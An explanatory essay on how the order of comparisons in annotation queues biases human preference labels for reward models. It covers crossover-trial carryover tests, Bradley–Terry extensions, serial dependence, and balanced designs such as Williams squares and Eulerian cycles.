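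With the same 453 people, a test using only first answers has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20 points, but the carryover test has the same chance only if carryover differs by at least 0.34 points. Liu and Zhang show that the carryover test is always the weaker of the two when a person's answers in the two periods are not negatively correlated and differential carryover is no larger than the treatment effect. A study large enough for a reliable carryover test can therefore detect the treatment effect without using the second period.

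Annotation studies also need large samples. In the safety and coding example, detecting the 10-point difference from first choices alone with 80% power takes about 770 annotators. Detecting the 6-point carryover takes at least 4,200, and more if annotators who choose the longer response once tend to do so again. These figures assume one comparison of each type per annotator. Longer queues provide far more information, but using it requires a different design.

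Liu and Zhang also measured how the two-stage procedure performs on data like those from the welfare study. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when the two orders had equal carryover. When carryover differed by 0.19 points, coverage was as low as 43.3%. A gap that size shifts the pooled estimate by 0.095 points, nearly three times its standard error, but the carryover test would detect it in only about a third of samples. In a second simulation, with a different gap, coverage fell to about 37% as the sample grew. It recovered only when the sample was large enough to make the test so powerful that the analyst nearly always discarded the second period.

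They advise basing the decision to pool on whether the subject matter gives reason to expect about equal carryover. That case is easy to make when one comparison is about Python and the other is about Java, but hard when one is about coding and the other is about graphic threats.

With equal carryover, the pooled estimate of the difference between two item types is correct but the labels are still biased, which is a problem for a labeling project though not for a survey experiment. If A and B both make annotators 6 points more likely to choose the longer response in the next comparison, a reward model trained on all the labels would learn from that excess. The project can't solve this by keeping only the first label from each annotator, because in a queue of 200 it would discard the other 199. Crossover methods are most useful when a project wants to compare two conditions, such as two interfaces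 or two versions of its guidelines.

### How much carryover a result can withstand

An analyst who can't show that carryover is equal can still work out how unequal it would have to be to overturn the result. Liu and Zhang define the gap as B's carryover minus A's, the opposite of $\lambda$ above, so the pooled estimate is too high by half the gap. Subtracting half of a supposed gap corrects the estimate without changing its standard error. The smallest gap that makes a significant result non-significant at the 5% level, as a multiple of the pooled estimate, is

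$$2\left(1 - \frac{1.96}{|t|}\right)$$

where $t$ is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. With a $t$ of 6, the result tolerates any gap up to 1.35 times the estimate. The multiple can never exceed 2, however large the study, because a gap of twice the estimate means that the true effect is zero.

Suppose the 7-point estimate in the safety and coding example has a standard error of 1.5 points. Then $t$ is 4.7, and the carryover from B would have to exceed the carryover from A by 8.1 points to make the result non-significant. A has the larger carryover here, so correcting for the difference would strengthen the result.

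In eight papers with significant pooled results, Liu and Zhang found that the absolute size of the estimated gap averaged 0.35 times the pooled estimate, while the gap needed to overturn a result averaged 1.17 times that estimate. The estimated gap was larger than the gap needed in only one paper, and there it had the wrong sign to overturn the result. These estimates come from the same noisy comparison as the carryover test, but noise tends to inflate absolute values, so typical gaps are probably even smaller. The analysis only supports the direction of an effect, so it does not help much when a project needs the size, for instance to correct a reward model's scores.

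Shi and Ye reach a similar result relying only on random assignment. They use potential outcomes, the results each person would have had under every possible order. They define the carryover effect as the change in the second outcome from having A first instead of B. If this effect is positive on average, pooling underestimates A's advantage, and a one-sided test for that advantage produces false positives less often than its stated rate. If it is negative, pooling overestimates the advantage, and the test produces them more often.

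A crossover biased by carryover can still have more power than first-period data alone. Shi and Ye calculate that if the treatment effect is the same in both periods and a person's outcomes in the two periods have a correlation of 0.5, pooling the periods detects the effect more often until positive carryover removes half of it. The limit is 41% with a correlation of 0.3 and 61% with 0.7. In the example, carryover removes 3 points out of 10, so pooling would still be the better way to find out whether safety and coding differ at all.

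This argument fails if carryover can occur without a treatment effect. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 50% of the time on both item types, but type A still raises that rate by 6 points on the next item. Pooling then shows a false 3-point advantage for B. Koner reports that in 1986 the statisticians Andrew Willan and Joseph Pater argued that psychological carryover cannot occur unless the treatments differ in effect. That is reasonable for a drug and a placebo, since a drug that does nothing has no effect to carry over. It is much less convincing for item types. Annotators could favor long responses to a threat as often as long responses to a coding question, yet still be more cautious on the item after the threat.

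Shi and Ye also define the second-period treatment effect differently from the standard model, as the difference between people who had A both times and people who had B both times. If A adds 6 points to whatever follows it, including another A, that difference is 16 points (66% against 50%). This is the effect for annotators who specialize in one type, whereas the standard model's 10 points is the effect for single comparisons with nothing before them. The effect for specialists matters to a project that plans to give safety comparisons to a dedicated team, but an AB/BA design doesn't observe it because every annotator switches types.

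### Washout

A washout that prevented carryover would avoid all of these difficulties. For drugs, researchers can in theory leave a gap between treatments that is long enough to make carryover negligible. If half of the remaining drug leaves the body each day, about 3% is left after five days. Another option is an active washout, in which patients start the second treatment immediately but researchers wait for its effect to settle before measuring anything.

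Nobody has measured a half-life for an annotator's change of standards. The Bing data give only a rough indication: judges' tendency to repeat their first label declined over more than ten labels. In a queue, an active washout would mean that annotators start the new item type and the analysis excludes their first few labels. If carryover halved with each comparison, a 6-point effect on the first label would fall to 0.75 points by the fourth, so the analysis could discard the first three. But in a queue that changes type every few comparisons, discarding three labels after each change would remove most of the data.

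Behavioral carryover, like the habits Shi and Ye worry about in the HIV-prevention trial, may not fade predictably. Annotators who learned to penalize flattery under one set of guidelines will probably still notice it a week later under another. A planned washout may be too short even for a drug, as the two weeks in the donepezil trial may have been.

*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six survey experiments on 13,163 people, which randomly varied whether each person answered once or twice. In three experiments, people who answered twice saw two versions of a question, as in a crossover. In the other three, they answered the same question before and after receiving some information. Treatment effects were 20% smaller on average when people answered twice. In the three crossover experiments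 alone, the reduction was 15% and not statistically significant, partly because answering twice greatly increased the effect in one sample of one experiment. Pooling the two periods halves the bias from differential carryover, so differential carryover would have to equal 30% of the treatment effect to cause a 15% reduction.

Jordan and colleagues also randomly varied the number of survey items between the two answers, from zero to about 20, including some questions about American football. More separation did not restore the effects. Each extra item reduced them further, by about 1.4% of the average effect. The added items often included other repeated questions, which may have had effects of their own, so this small decline isn't good evidence that filler does harm. The result suggests that a few minutes of unrelated questions are a poor washout for judgments. It doesn't show whether a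 night's sleep would work better, or whether carryover between different prompts fades faster than carryover between two versions of the same question.

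## What randomly ordered comparisons identify

With $g$ orders and $p$ positions, Koner counts $(g-1)(p-1)$ independent differences that remain after accounting for the average of each order and each position. The AB/BA design has only one, while a hundred annotators who each label 200 comparisons in their own random order give 19,701. But some sequence effects always occur together, so random ordering can't separate them.

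### A model of one choice

The Bradley–Terry model needs three additions to describe a choice in a queue: a habit of favoring one side, a pull from the previous choice, and weights on the responses' attributes that shift with position and predecessor. The log-odds of choosing the response on the left are then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = (r_L - r_R) + h + \gamma c + \sum_k (\pi_{k,t} + \lambda_{k,p})(x_{L,k} - x_{R,k})$$

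The scores $r_L$ and $r_R$ describe how the annotator would judge the left and right responses if no comparison came before them. The side habit $h$ is positive for an annotator who tends to choose the left response. The previous choice $c$ is 1 if the annotator last chose left, −1 if they last chose right, and 0 in the first slot, while $\gamma$ is the strength and direction of its effect on the current choice. Each $x_k$ is the amount of some attribute in a response, such as caution or length. The weight on that attribute changes by $\pi_{k,t}$ at position $t$ and by $\lambda_{k,p}$ after a predecessor of type $p$. Both changes are zero in the first slot. Annotators have different tastes, so strictly speaking each has their own scores and side habit.

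For example, an annotator might compare two responses to the question about the blocked drain. The cautious response is on the left and is one unit more cautious than the direct one. In the previous comparison, about the threats, the annotator picked the response on the left.

| Term | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | −0.5 | The cautious response normally trails |
| Side habit | +0.1 | The annotator leans slightly left |
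| Previous choice | −0.2 | The annotator tends to alternate sides |
| Position | −0.1 | Late in the queue, caution counts for less |
| Predecessor | +1.0 | After the threats, caution counts for more |
| Total | +0.3 | 57% choose the cautious response |

In the first slot, without a side habit, 38% would choose it.

Economists have looked for the same kinds of effect in surveys that ask people to choose repeatedly between options. In *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012) asked people about improvements to tap water and tested whether position and earlier choice tasks changed how much weight they gave to attributes, how much they liked particular options, and how random their answers were. In *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, Day and Pinto Prades found that the particular order of the tasks matters,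 not just each task's position in the sequence. Choices like these are closer to preference labels than ratings are, although they concern public goods rather than text.

If a score is a weighted sum of attributes, an annotator becoming more random is equivalent to all the weights shrinking by the same proportion, so the model doesn't need a separate term for the added randomness. Other shifts affect only some attributes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labelers may favor a response because it is long, or because it sounds confident when it is wrong, and a tired annotator might do either more often.

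### What cancels within a comparison

The model has no term for mood or harshness. As in the plain Bradley–Terry model, a shift that affects both responses equally drops out of the difference.

Ham and colleagues rely on the same reasoning in their carryover test for forced-choice surveys. They don't expect the previous pair of profiles to affect the current choice by itself, so they test only for interactions between the previous profiles and the attributes of the current ones. In their example, a respondent changes how they weigh attributes, giving more weight to country of origin after deciding that they gave too much to profession last time. But the previous pair would have an effect by itself if the side a respondent chose last time affects the side they choose next, because they probably chose left if the stronger profile was on the left. Testing only for interactions could easily miss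 this effect.

A change in the weight annotators give an attribute affects a comparison only when the two responses differ in that attribute. Extra weight on caution does not affect the choice between two equally cautious responses, however strong the carryover. Researchers can therefore judge how much carryover could affect their labels by counting the pairs that differ in caution, length or any other attribute whose weight they expect to carry over.

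Randomizing the sides stops side habits from favoring either response on average, but the habits don't cancel within a single comparison, and a large one makes the measured lead too small. Suppose response A leads by 1, which should give it 73% of choices, and the annotator has a side habit of 2 toward the left. They choose A 95% of the time when it is on the left and 27% when it is on the right. The average is 61%, which is what a lead of only 0.45 would produce with no side habit. A habit as small as the one among Bing's experienced judges barely shrinks the measured lead.

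Graded answers bring back some of the problems of ratings. Suppose annotators also say whether a response is "slightly" or "much" better, and choose "much" when the gap they perceive exceeds a threshold. If A's true lead is 1 and the threshold is 1.5, they call A much better 38% of the time. If an earlier pair with a huge gap raises the threshold to 2.5, they do so only 18% of the time, though they still prefer A 73% of the time. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove the threshold's effect, because the threshold applies to the difference. This matters when a project trains on the strength of preferences or keeps only the "much better" labels, because the threshold then affects which labels are used or how much weight they get.

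### What separate random orders identify

A hypothetical project has 5,000 comparisons, split equally among five item types, and collects four labels on each. A hundred annotators each judge 200 comparisons. The software draws each annotator's comparisons at random, shuffles their order separately for each annotator, and randomizes which response appears on which side. The analyst records whether the annotator chose the more cautious response.

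When the order is random, the comparisons at the start of the queue are no different on average from those at the end, so any difference in choices is an effect of position. If everyone finishes, the first 50 positions and the last 50 contain 5,000 labels each, and the difference between them has a standard error of about one percentage point. If some annotators quit early, the analyst should compare early and late labels from the same people.

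Random order also makes the type of the previous comparison independent of the current comparison. About 4,000 labels follow a safety comparison and about 4,000 follow a coding one. Suppose annotators choose the more cautious response 54% of the time after a safety comparison and 50% of the time after a coding one. The 4-point difference, with a standard error of about 1.1 points, estimates the effect on cautious choices of following a safety comparison rather than a coding one.

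Koner notes that classical crossover models assume a treatment's carryover is the same whether the next treatment is identical or different. This may well be false. For example, a second threat may seem less shocking than the first. With about 800 labels for each of the 25 ordered pairs of types, the project can test the assumption with a standard error of 2.5 points per contrast. Comparing labels by what the annotator saw two or three places earlier would also show how fast carryover fades, since the shuffle randomizes those comparisons too. Differences between individual annotators are harder to estimate, because each person supplies only about 40 labels after each type, which gives a standard error of 11 points for one person's contrast.

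### What random order cannot separate

The average carryover across comparison types is not identifiable. Suppose safety comparisons add 1.0 to the weight on caution in the next comparison, and every other type adds 0.2. The analyst can recover the difference of 0.8. But the choices would be the same if safety comparisons added 0.8, the other types added nothing, and the weight on caution were 0.2 higher at every position from the second onward. Every comparison after the first has a predecessor, so carryover that all types share can't be distinguished from a position effect.

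Only the first slot has no predecessor. The change from the first slot to the second combines average carryover with the effect of one comparison's worth of practice and fatigue. If practice and fatigue build up smoothly, a sudden jump between the two slots would be evidence of carryover. But carryover that takes several comparisons to build would produce no jump. The estimate of the jump also has a standard error of about 7 points, because the project has only 100 first-slot labels.

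If judging an earlier comparison, whatever its type, makes annotators more critical of flattery, for example, the reward model learns from that more critical judgment in 19,900 of the project's 20,000 labels. No contrast between predecessor types will reveal the effect.

Fatigue and practice are also hard to separate, because both grow with position. A flat trend can mean that neither has any effect or that they offset each other. Ham and colleagues' test for a "fatigue effect" detects any change in how the same pair would fare earlier or later, including a change from practice. They also cite a 2018 study by Bansak and others that raised the number of forced choices per respondent to 30 and found that the results held up. That finding is reassuring about short queues of paired choices but provides little evidence about the 180th comparison of the day.

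Randomly timed breaks would let the project measure how a break affects the next few labels, but attributing that effect to fatigue assumes that rest restores attention without undoing practice or calibration.

Carryover from a single comparison can be estimated in principle, but not with only a few labels per comparison. Only about four labels in the whole project come immediately after any particular threat, so the standard error of its effect is 25 points. An especially disturbing comparison could have a much larger effect than the average for its type without anyone being able to tell. If the people running the project suspect in advance that certain comparisons have unusually large effects, they can treat them as a separate type or collect many more labels on them.

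### One shared order

All of this depends on shuffling separately for each annotator. If everyone works through the same list, $g$ is 1 and Koner's formula leaves zero differences. Suppose 500 annotators all judge the drain question fourth, just after the threats, and 38% choose the direct response. The margin of error is about four percentage points, but the analyst can't tell whether the direct response is behind by 0.5 in log-odds, or is ahead by 0.5 and the threats lowered its result by 1. The translation batches that Mathur and colleagues analyzed and the tweet batches of Beck and colleagues had this flaw.

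A shared random order still gives some information about average effects, because the comparisons that came late or followed a threat were chosen at random. But the sample size is the number of comparisons, not the number of labels. In a list of 200 comparisons, only 40 follow each type. If the share of annotators choosing the cautious response has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across comparisons, the estimated difference between two predecessor types has a margin of error of 11 points, even with a million annotators.

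| Quantity | Separate random orders | One shared random order |
|---|---|---|
| Average side habit, with random sides | Yes | Yes |
| Average effect of position, all causes together | Yes | Roughly, if there are many comparisons |
| Difference in carryover between two item types | Yes | Roughly, if there are many comparisons |
| Average carryover of all types | No | No |
| Fatigue apart from practice | No | No |
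| Carryover from one particular comparison | Only with many labels on it | No |
| Preference on one comparison, averaged over positions and predecessors | Yes | No |
| Effect of the previous answer | Only with further assumptions | Only with further assumptions |

### The previous comparison and the previous answer

Because the comparisons are randomly ordered, differences between labels that follow different types of comparison can be read as causal effects. Differences between labels that follow a "left" answer and labels that follow a "right" answer are only correlations, because the annotator chose the previous answer. The same limit applies to measuring a pull toward the kind of response the annotator chose last time, such as the cautious one. That pull does more harm than a pull toward one side, since randomizing the sides doesn't cancel it.

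Radbruch and Schiprowski's *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* uses data from job and admissions interviews in which candidates were assigned to evaluators and time slots nearly at random. Evaluators gave lower assessments when the other candidates they saw were better, and the previous candidate mattered most. Chance largely determined how good that candidate was, so this is good evidence of a contrast effect. Successive votes were also negatively correlated, by up to 40%. That correlation alone doesn't show whether evaluators were reacting to the previous candidate or to their own previous vote.

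Stable differences between annotators alone can make answers look as if they influence each other. Suppose half of the annotators choose the cautious response 60% of the time, the other half choose it 40% of the time, and nobody is affected by their last answer. Someone who has just chosen the cautious response is more likely to belong to the first half. Across all annotators, people therefore choose the cautious response 52% of the time after a cautious choice and 48% of the time after a direct one.

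Econometricians have long worked on this problem. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) calls a real influence of past outcomes "true dynamics" and an apparent influence created by differences between people "spurious dynamics". *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) used data on 5,097 Americans to estimate how much working in one year raises the chance of working in the next. The estimate was about twice as large when the analysis ignored permanent differences between people.

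Long queues make this easier to handle, because the analyst can estimate each annotator's tastes from their own labels. In short queues, comparing each annotator only with themselves introduces an error in the opposite direction. If an annotator chooses sides by coin toss in ten comparisons, their share of "left" will on average be 11 percentage points lower after a "left" than after a "right", because for any given total of "left" choices, each one leaves fewer among the other comparisons. With 200 comparisons, the gap is half a point.

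Slow drift in an annotator's leanings, such as a lenient ten minutes, is harder to handle than stable differences. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) simulated observers whose previous choice had no effect on the next, but drift in their decision criterion made it look as though it did. The drift also made the observers seem less sensitive to the evidence than they were. A drifting habit of favoring one side would shrink the estimated gap between two responses in the same way.

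Drift can be fast enough to resemble carryover. Vloeberghs and colleagues fitted their model to 2,790 perceptual judgments from each of 20 people. The criterion kept between 81% and 96% of its deviation from the average from one judgment to the next, so a deviation halved in 3 to 17 judgments. If annotators' criteria drift similarly, the drift would fade over about as many comparisons as the anchoring at Bing.

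One popular correction uses the fact that an answer can't influence earlier answers. The analyst measures how strongly each choice predicts the one before it, attributes that to drift, and subtracts it from how strongly the choice predicts the next one. Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, showed that this works when there is drift and no real influence but fails for many kinds of real influence. For example, if an annotator has no drift but repeats their last choice of side 60% of the time, each choice matches both the one before it and the one after it 60% of the time, so the subtraction gives zero even though the influence is real.

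Gupta and Brody recommend modeling drift and influence together, as Vloeberghs and colleagues later did with as few as 500 judgments per person. The estimates then depend on the assumed form of the drift. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) describes a weaker check. If an annotator's choices depend only on stable tastes and current conditions, rearranging the choices among comparisons made under the same conditions should give an equally likely sequence. If the data fail this check, the previous answer may be affecting the next one, a passing mood may be linking neighboring answers, or tastes may be changing, but the check doesn't distinguish among these causes.

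#### The previous item as an instrument

The effect of one answer on the next can also be estimated with an instrument, a variable that changes the previous answer at random and affects the next choice in no other way. One candidate is the randomly assigned side on which the stronger response appeared last time. Suppose annotators choose the stronger response 80% of the time. They then choose left 80% of the time when it is on the left and 20% when it is on the right, a difference of 60 points. If their next choice is "left" 3 points more often when the stronger response was last on the left than when it was on the right, the estimated effect of having chosen left is 3 divided by 0.6, or 5 points. Stable habits and slow drift don't bias this estimate, because neither affects where the software put the stronger response.

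The method makes three assumptions besides random side assignment. First, the instrument must change the previous answer, which is easy to check. Second, putting the stronger response on the left must not make anyone less likely to choose left. Third, the instrument must affect the next choice only through the previous answer. This third assumption is by far the most doubtful. Even if all three hold, the estimate covers only the answers that depended on which side the stronger response was on.

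Experiments on perception give reason to doubt the last assumption. In *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*, Gallagher and Benton (2024) asked people to judge the orientation of visual stimuli. They set the current orientation between the previous one and the person's answer to it. Judgments moved toward the previous answer and away from the previous stimulus. *Serial dependence in estimates of the monetary value of coins* found the same pattern when people estimated how much money they saw. In an analysis of the previous display alone, estimates had seemed to move toward that display, because large displays lead to large answers.

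If preference labels work this way, the instrument could produce a badly wrong estimate. Suppose choosing left raises the chance of choosing left on the next comparison by 5 points, but seeing the stronger response on the left lowers it by 3. The observed difference would then be 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 0, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the previous answer has no effect. Using the previous item type as the instrument would be even worse, because a threat can make annotators cautious regardless of how they answer it.

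Experimenters could separate the two by changing the task. *Perceptual decisions are biased toward relevant prior choices* found no bias from the locations of earlier stimuli when observers did not have to judge location. In a labeling project, annotators could read some comparisons without labeling them. Any effect of those comparisons on the next label would have to come from the item. Researchers could also randomize the answer that annotators believe they gave, as *Aligning to Illusions* did by swapping responses. In 200 trials with 50 people, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. The paper also cites earlier work in which people's later choices of faces followed preferences that experimenters had falsely attributed to them. Comparing the next label after swapped and unswapped trials would measure this influence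 among annotators, though it requires deceiving them.

Most projects don't need to separate the two. The total effect of the previous comparison is enough to find out how much the order of the queue changes the labels, and random order identifies differences in that effect. Separating the two matters when choosing a remedy. Moving the threats to a separate queue helps if the item causes the effect, but not if annotators are trying to balance their own answers.

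### Which preference to estimate

Each label from a randomly ordered queue is a judgment made at a particular position, after a particular comparison. Averaging many such labels gives the preference under that queue's mix of positions and preceding comparisons, so queues with different mixes can give different averages, each correct for its own queue. In the drain example, the direct answer gets 38% of choices after a threat and 62% otherwise. It got 50% when threats preceded half of the labels, and would get 57% if they preceded 20%.

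Ham and colleagues describe the same dependence in surveys about political candidates. The usual analysis averages the effect of a candidate's gender over all the other traits the researchers varied. One study found no such average effect for congressional candidates, but a later one suggested that this result depended on how the researchers had mixed traits such as party and policy positions. Ham and colleagues applied a different test to the same data and found that gender did matter.

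A project could instead aim for the isolated judgment, the choice an annotator would make with nothing before it. First-slot labels come closer to that, just as the first period of a crossover trial is free of carryover. But annotators in the first slot have usually just read guidelines and worked through practice examples, and some have come from another labeling job. They are also at their least calibrated, so their judgments may not be what the project wants the reward model to learn.

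The average over the queue seems the better target for most training data, provided the project team chooses the mix deliberately. Someone asking about a drain has probably not just read a threat, so a mix with fewer threats before ordinary questions is closer to how people use the product. First-slot labels are more useful as a check. If they differ from the rest by much more than chance would explain, the queue is changing preferences overall, though the difference doesn't show whether average carryover or position is responsible.

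Random order also gives every comparison the same mix of predecessors only in expectation. With four labels per comparison and 20% safety items, 41% of comparisons will have no label that follows a safety item, and 18% will have two or more. In the drain example, the expected share of labels favoring the direct answer is 62% with no threat among the predecessors and 50% with two. The reward model would fit that difference as if it came from the responses.

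### Whether an order-free preference exists

On one view, people construct many of their preferences while answering, so annotators may have no prior preferences for the queue to shift. An isolated judgment would then be no more genuine than the fortieth in a queue, because having no earlier comparisons is also a context, and correcting labels for order would replace one arbitrary answer with another.

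Some recent evidence supports this. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had scored very similar material twice on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, and in 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Dropping the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

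These are ratings, though, so some of the differences could come from changes in strictness that would cancel in a comparison. The swap experiment used paired choices, but participants could have had a preference and still missed the swap. The texts were unfamiliar, and participants may have forgotten which one they picked. Some justified the swapped choice with reasons that fitted their original one, which suggests that part of the preference had survived.

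One possible reply is that people have stable values and the queue affects only how they express them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) separates values from expression in this way. Participants compared short drives in a game with fixed rewards, such as one point for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Training people or rewording the question changed which drive they preferred, although the rewards stayed the same. The separation is convincing there because the researchers set the rewards, but nobody has set the value of a paragraph about toxic fumes.

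A better reply is that the effect of order can be defined without assuming that annotators have stable values. It is the difference between how often they choose a response after a comparison involving a threat and how often they choose it after one involving code. Random assignment identifies this difference whether or not annotators have a true preference. The average over contexts is also meaningful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts is a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

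They add that some answers reflect no preference at all, as when a person gives wildly different scores to the same greeting, and that others vary with things the AI system should not learn, such as presentation order. Averaging fixes neither problem, because a 75% that reflects competing considerations gives a reward model the same signal as a 75% that reflects how often threats came first.

Sequence effects are therefore still meaningful despite the objection, but $r_L - r_R$ is the score gap in a reference condition that someone has to choose, not the annotator's real opinion. If 62% of annotators prefer the direct answer about the drain after seeing code and 38% prefer it after seeing a threat, which figure the reward model should learn can't be determined from the data.

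## Sequences that balance position and predecessor

Random order spreads positions and predecessors evenly only on average. In a randomly ordered queue of 200 comparisons, with 40 of each of five types, an annotator sees each ordered pair of different types, such as coding then safety, 8 times on average, but a single shuffle can easily produce as few as 4 or as many as 12. A balanced order shows every annotator each of these pairs 8 times.

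Balanced orders are as free from bias as random ones if software randomly assigns item types to places in the design, orders to annotators, and comparisons of each type to that type's slots. Balance also makes estimates more precise. For a single annotator, the uneven counts in a shuffle raise the variance of the average for a given pair of types by about 8%. Across 100 annotators, each pair occurs about 800 times, give or take 23, and the increase is less than 0.1%. Balance therefore matters most for short queues, small groups and estimates about individual annotators. If four annotators each judge one comparison of each of four types in random order, an average of nearly four of the twelve ordered pairs never occur.

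Balancing item types doesn't ensure that each comparison has balanced predecessors. If a comparison gets four labels, all four could still come right after a coding item. To prevent this, the software has to place the comparison after different item types for different annotators.

### The Williams square

In 1949 the statistician E. J. Williams published a way to balance position and predecessor together. *Counterbalancing for immediate sequential effects*, a guide from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, explains how to construct the sequences. For four types numbered 0 to 3, the first row starts with 0 and then takes numbers alternately from the front and back of the remaining list, which gives 0, 1, 3, 2. Each later row adds 1 to every entry of the row above, with 3 becoming 0.

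| Annotator | Order | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 3 2 | 01, 13, 32 |
| 2 | 1 2 0 3 | 12, 20, 03 |
| 3 | 2 3 1 0 | 23, 31, 10 |
| 4 | 3 0 2 1 | 30, 02, 21 |

Each type appears once in every position, and each of the twelve ordered pairs of different types occurs once in adjacent positions. The pairs balance because the first row moves forward by 1, then 2, then 3, counting as on a clock face with four hours. Adding 1 to every entry keeps these steps the same but shifts their starting points, so each step size starts once from each type.

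A simpler square with the rows 0123, 1230, 2301 and 3012 balances position but not predecessor. Type 1 follows type 0 three times and never follows type 2 or 3.

Williams squares are common in consumer research. In *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation and First-Order Carry-Over*, MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues (1989) recommended them for hall tests, in which members of the public try a series of products. Free software such as CRAN's *Package {crossdes}* (2022) builds the squares and checks existing designs for balance.

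### Odd numbers of types

The recipe fails when there are five types. The first row would need the steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 once each, which add up to 10, or two full turns of a five-hour clock, so the row would have to end on the type it started with. With an even number of types, the steps always add up to a whole number of turns plus half a turn, so the row ends on a different type.

Williams solved this by adding a second square containing every row in reverse. For five types, the recipe gives 0 1 4 2 3, with steps of 1, 3, 3 and 1. The reversed row, 3 2 4 1 0, has steps of 4, 2, 2 and 4. Together the two rows use each step twice, so every ordered pair occurs twice across the ten orders in the two squares.

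Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* states that an odd number of types requires two squares, but *Roman and Vatican crossover designs* (Ollis, 2021) reports that a single balanced square exists for every composite number, including 9 and 15. These single squares use a different kind of arithmetic from clock arithmetic. Sets of three squares also exist for every odd number above 3, so a project with five types can use 10, 15, 20 or any larger multiple of five annotators. With three types, the number of squares must be even.

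### Letting a type follow itself

In texts on crossover designs, a design is uniform if each type appears equally often in every position and equally often in every annotator's queue. It is balanced if each type comes immediately before every other type equally often. It is strongly balanced if each type also comes immediately before itself just as often.

A Williams square is uniform and balanced, but no type in it follows itself, which biases the raw averages. Suppose a safety comparison adds 6 percentage points to the share of cautious choices in the next comparison. Coding follows safety in one of its four appearances, which raises its average by 1.5 points. Safety never follows safety, so its average doesn't rise, and the measured lead of safety over coding is 1.5 points too small.

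A regression with carryover terms removes this bias, but it makes the estimates less precise. The formulas in Shah, Bose and Raghavarao (2005), in *Universal Optimality of Patterson's Crossover Designs*, imply that the comparison between types keeps the following fraction of its precision in a Williams design with $t$ types:

$$1 - \frac{1}{t^2 - t - 1}$$

The fraction is zero with two types, which is why the AB/BA design can't separate treatment from carryover. It rises to 80% with three types, 91% with four and 95% with five. Estimates of carryover also become much more precise. With five types, the standard error of the difference in carryover between two types is only 15% larger than the standard error of the difference between the types themselves. In a two-period design, the carryover standard error can be more than five times as large as the other.

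Strong balance avoids even this loss. For two types, Penn State gives the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. Across the four orders, each type appears twice in every position, and each of the adjacent pairs AA, AB, BA and BB occurs three times. If A is safety, each type follows safety in three of its eight appearances. Carryover therefore raises both averages by 2.25 points, so the difference between them is correct without adjustment.

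With more types, the easiest way to get strong balance is to repeat the last entry of every row in a Williams square, which turns 0132 into 01322. The design is no longer uniform, because each annotator sees one type twice and the others once. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, use separate carryover terms for each treatment only when the design is strongly balanced. In the simpler additive model, a balanced design with at least three types is enough to estimate those terms. But a design that is only balanced can't show what happens when a type follows itself, which is common in an ordinary labeling queue.

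### Cycles for long queues

Williams rows are only as long as the number of types, while an annotation queue can have hundreds of positions. Joining rows end to end would create a new pair at every join. A better method is to build one cycle that contains every ordered pair of types exactly once, including self-pairs, and repeat it as many times as the queue allows.

Brooks, in *Counterbalancing for Serial Order Carryover Effects in Experimental Condition Orders*, treats the task as a graph problem. Each of the four types is a point, with an arrow to every point, including itself. Each of the 16 arrows stands for one ordered pair, and a queue is a walk along the arrows. The aim is a closed walk that uses every arrow exactly once.

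Such a walk always exists, because every point has as many arrows coming in as going out. Whenever the walk enters a point other than its start, an unused arrow leads away, so it can only get stuck at the start. Detours can then cover any arrows still unused.

Starting from 0, for example, one can walk 0 0 1 0 2 0 3 and back to 0. This uses every arrow that touches 0 and leaves the nine arrows among 1, 2 and 3. A detour that starts and ends at 3 covers all nine: 3 1 1 2 1 3 2 2 3 3. Inserting it where the first walk reached 3 gives the full cycle:

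0 0 1 0 2 0 3 1 1 2 1 3 2 2 3 3, returning to 0.

The table shows the place in the cycle at which each type follows each predecessor. Place 17 is the return to 0.

| Predecessor | Followed by 0 | Followed by 1 | Followed by 2 | Followed by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 16 |

The first comparison in a queue has no predecessor, so the pair that closes the cycle would be missing. To supply that pair, the annotator starts with an extra lead-in comparison of the type that ends the cycle, and the analysis leaves it out. A break causes the same problem, because whatever the annotator did during the break comes between the comparisons on either side. In *The representation of object concepts across the brain* (2025), an imaging study of monkeys, each run of 17 trials began by repeating the last trial of the previous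 run. A labeling project could begin each session with a new comparison of the right type instead of a repeat.

In this cycle, type 0 appears mostly near the start and type 3 mostly near the end, so if annotators get tired, fatigue will affect type 3 more. Starting sixteen annotators at sixteen different points of the cycle cancels this effect across the group, because each type then appears four times in every position. Randomly assigning item types to the numbers also helps, and it gives annotators less chance to learn the pattern.

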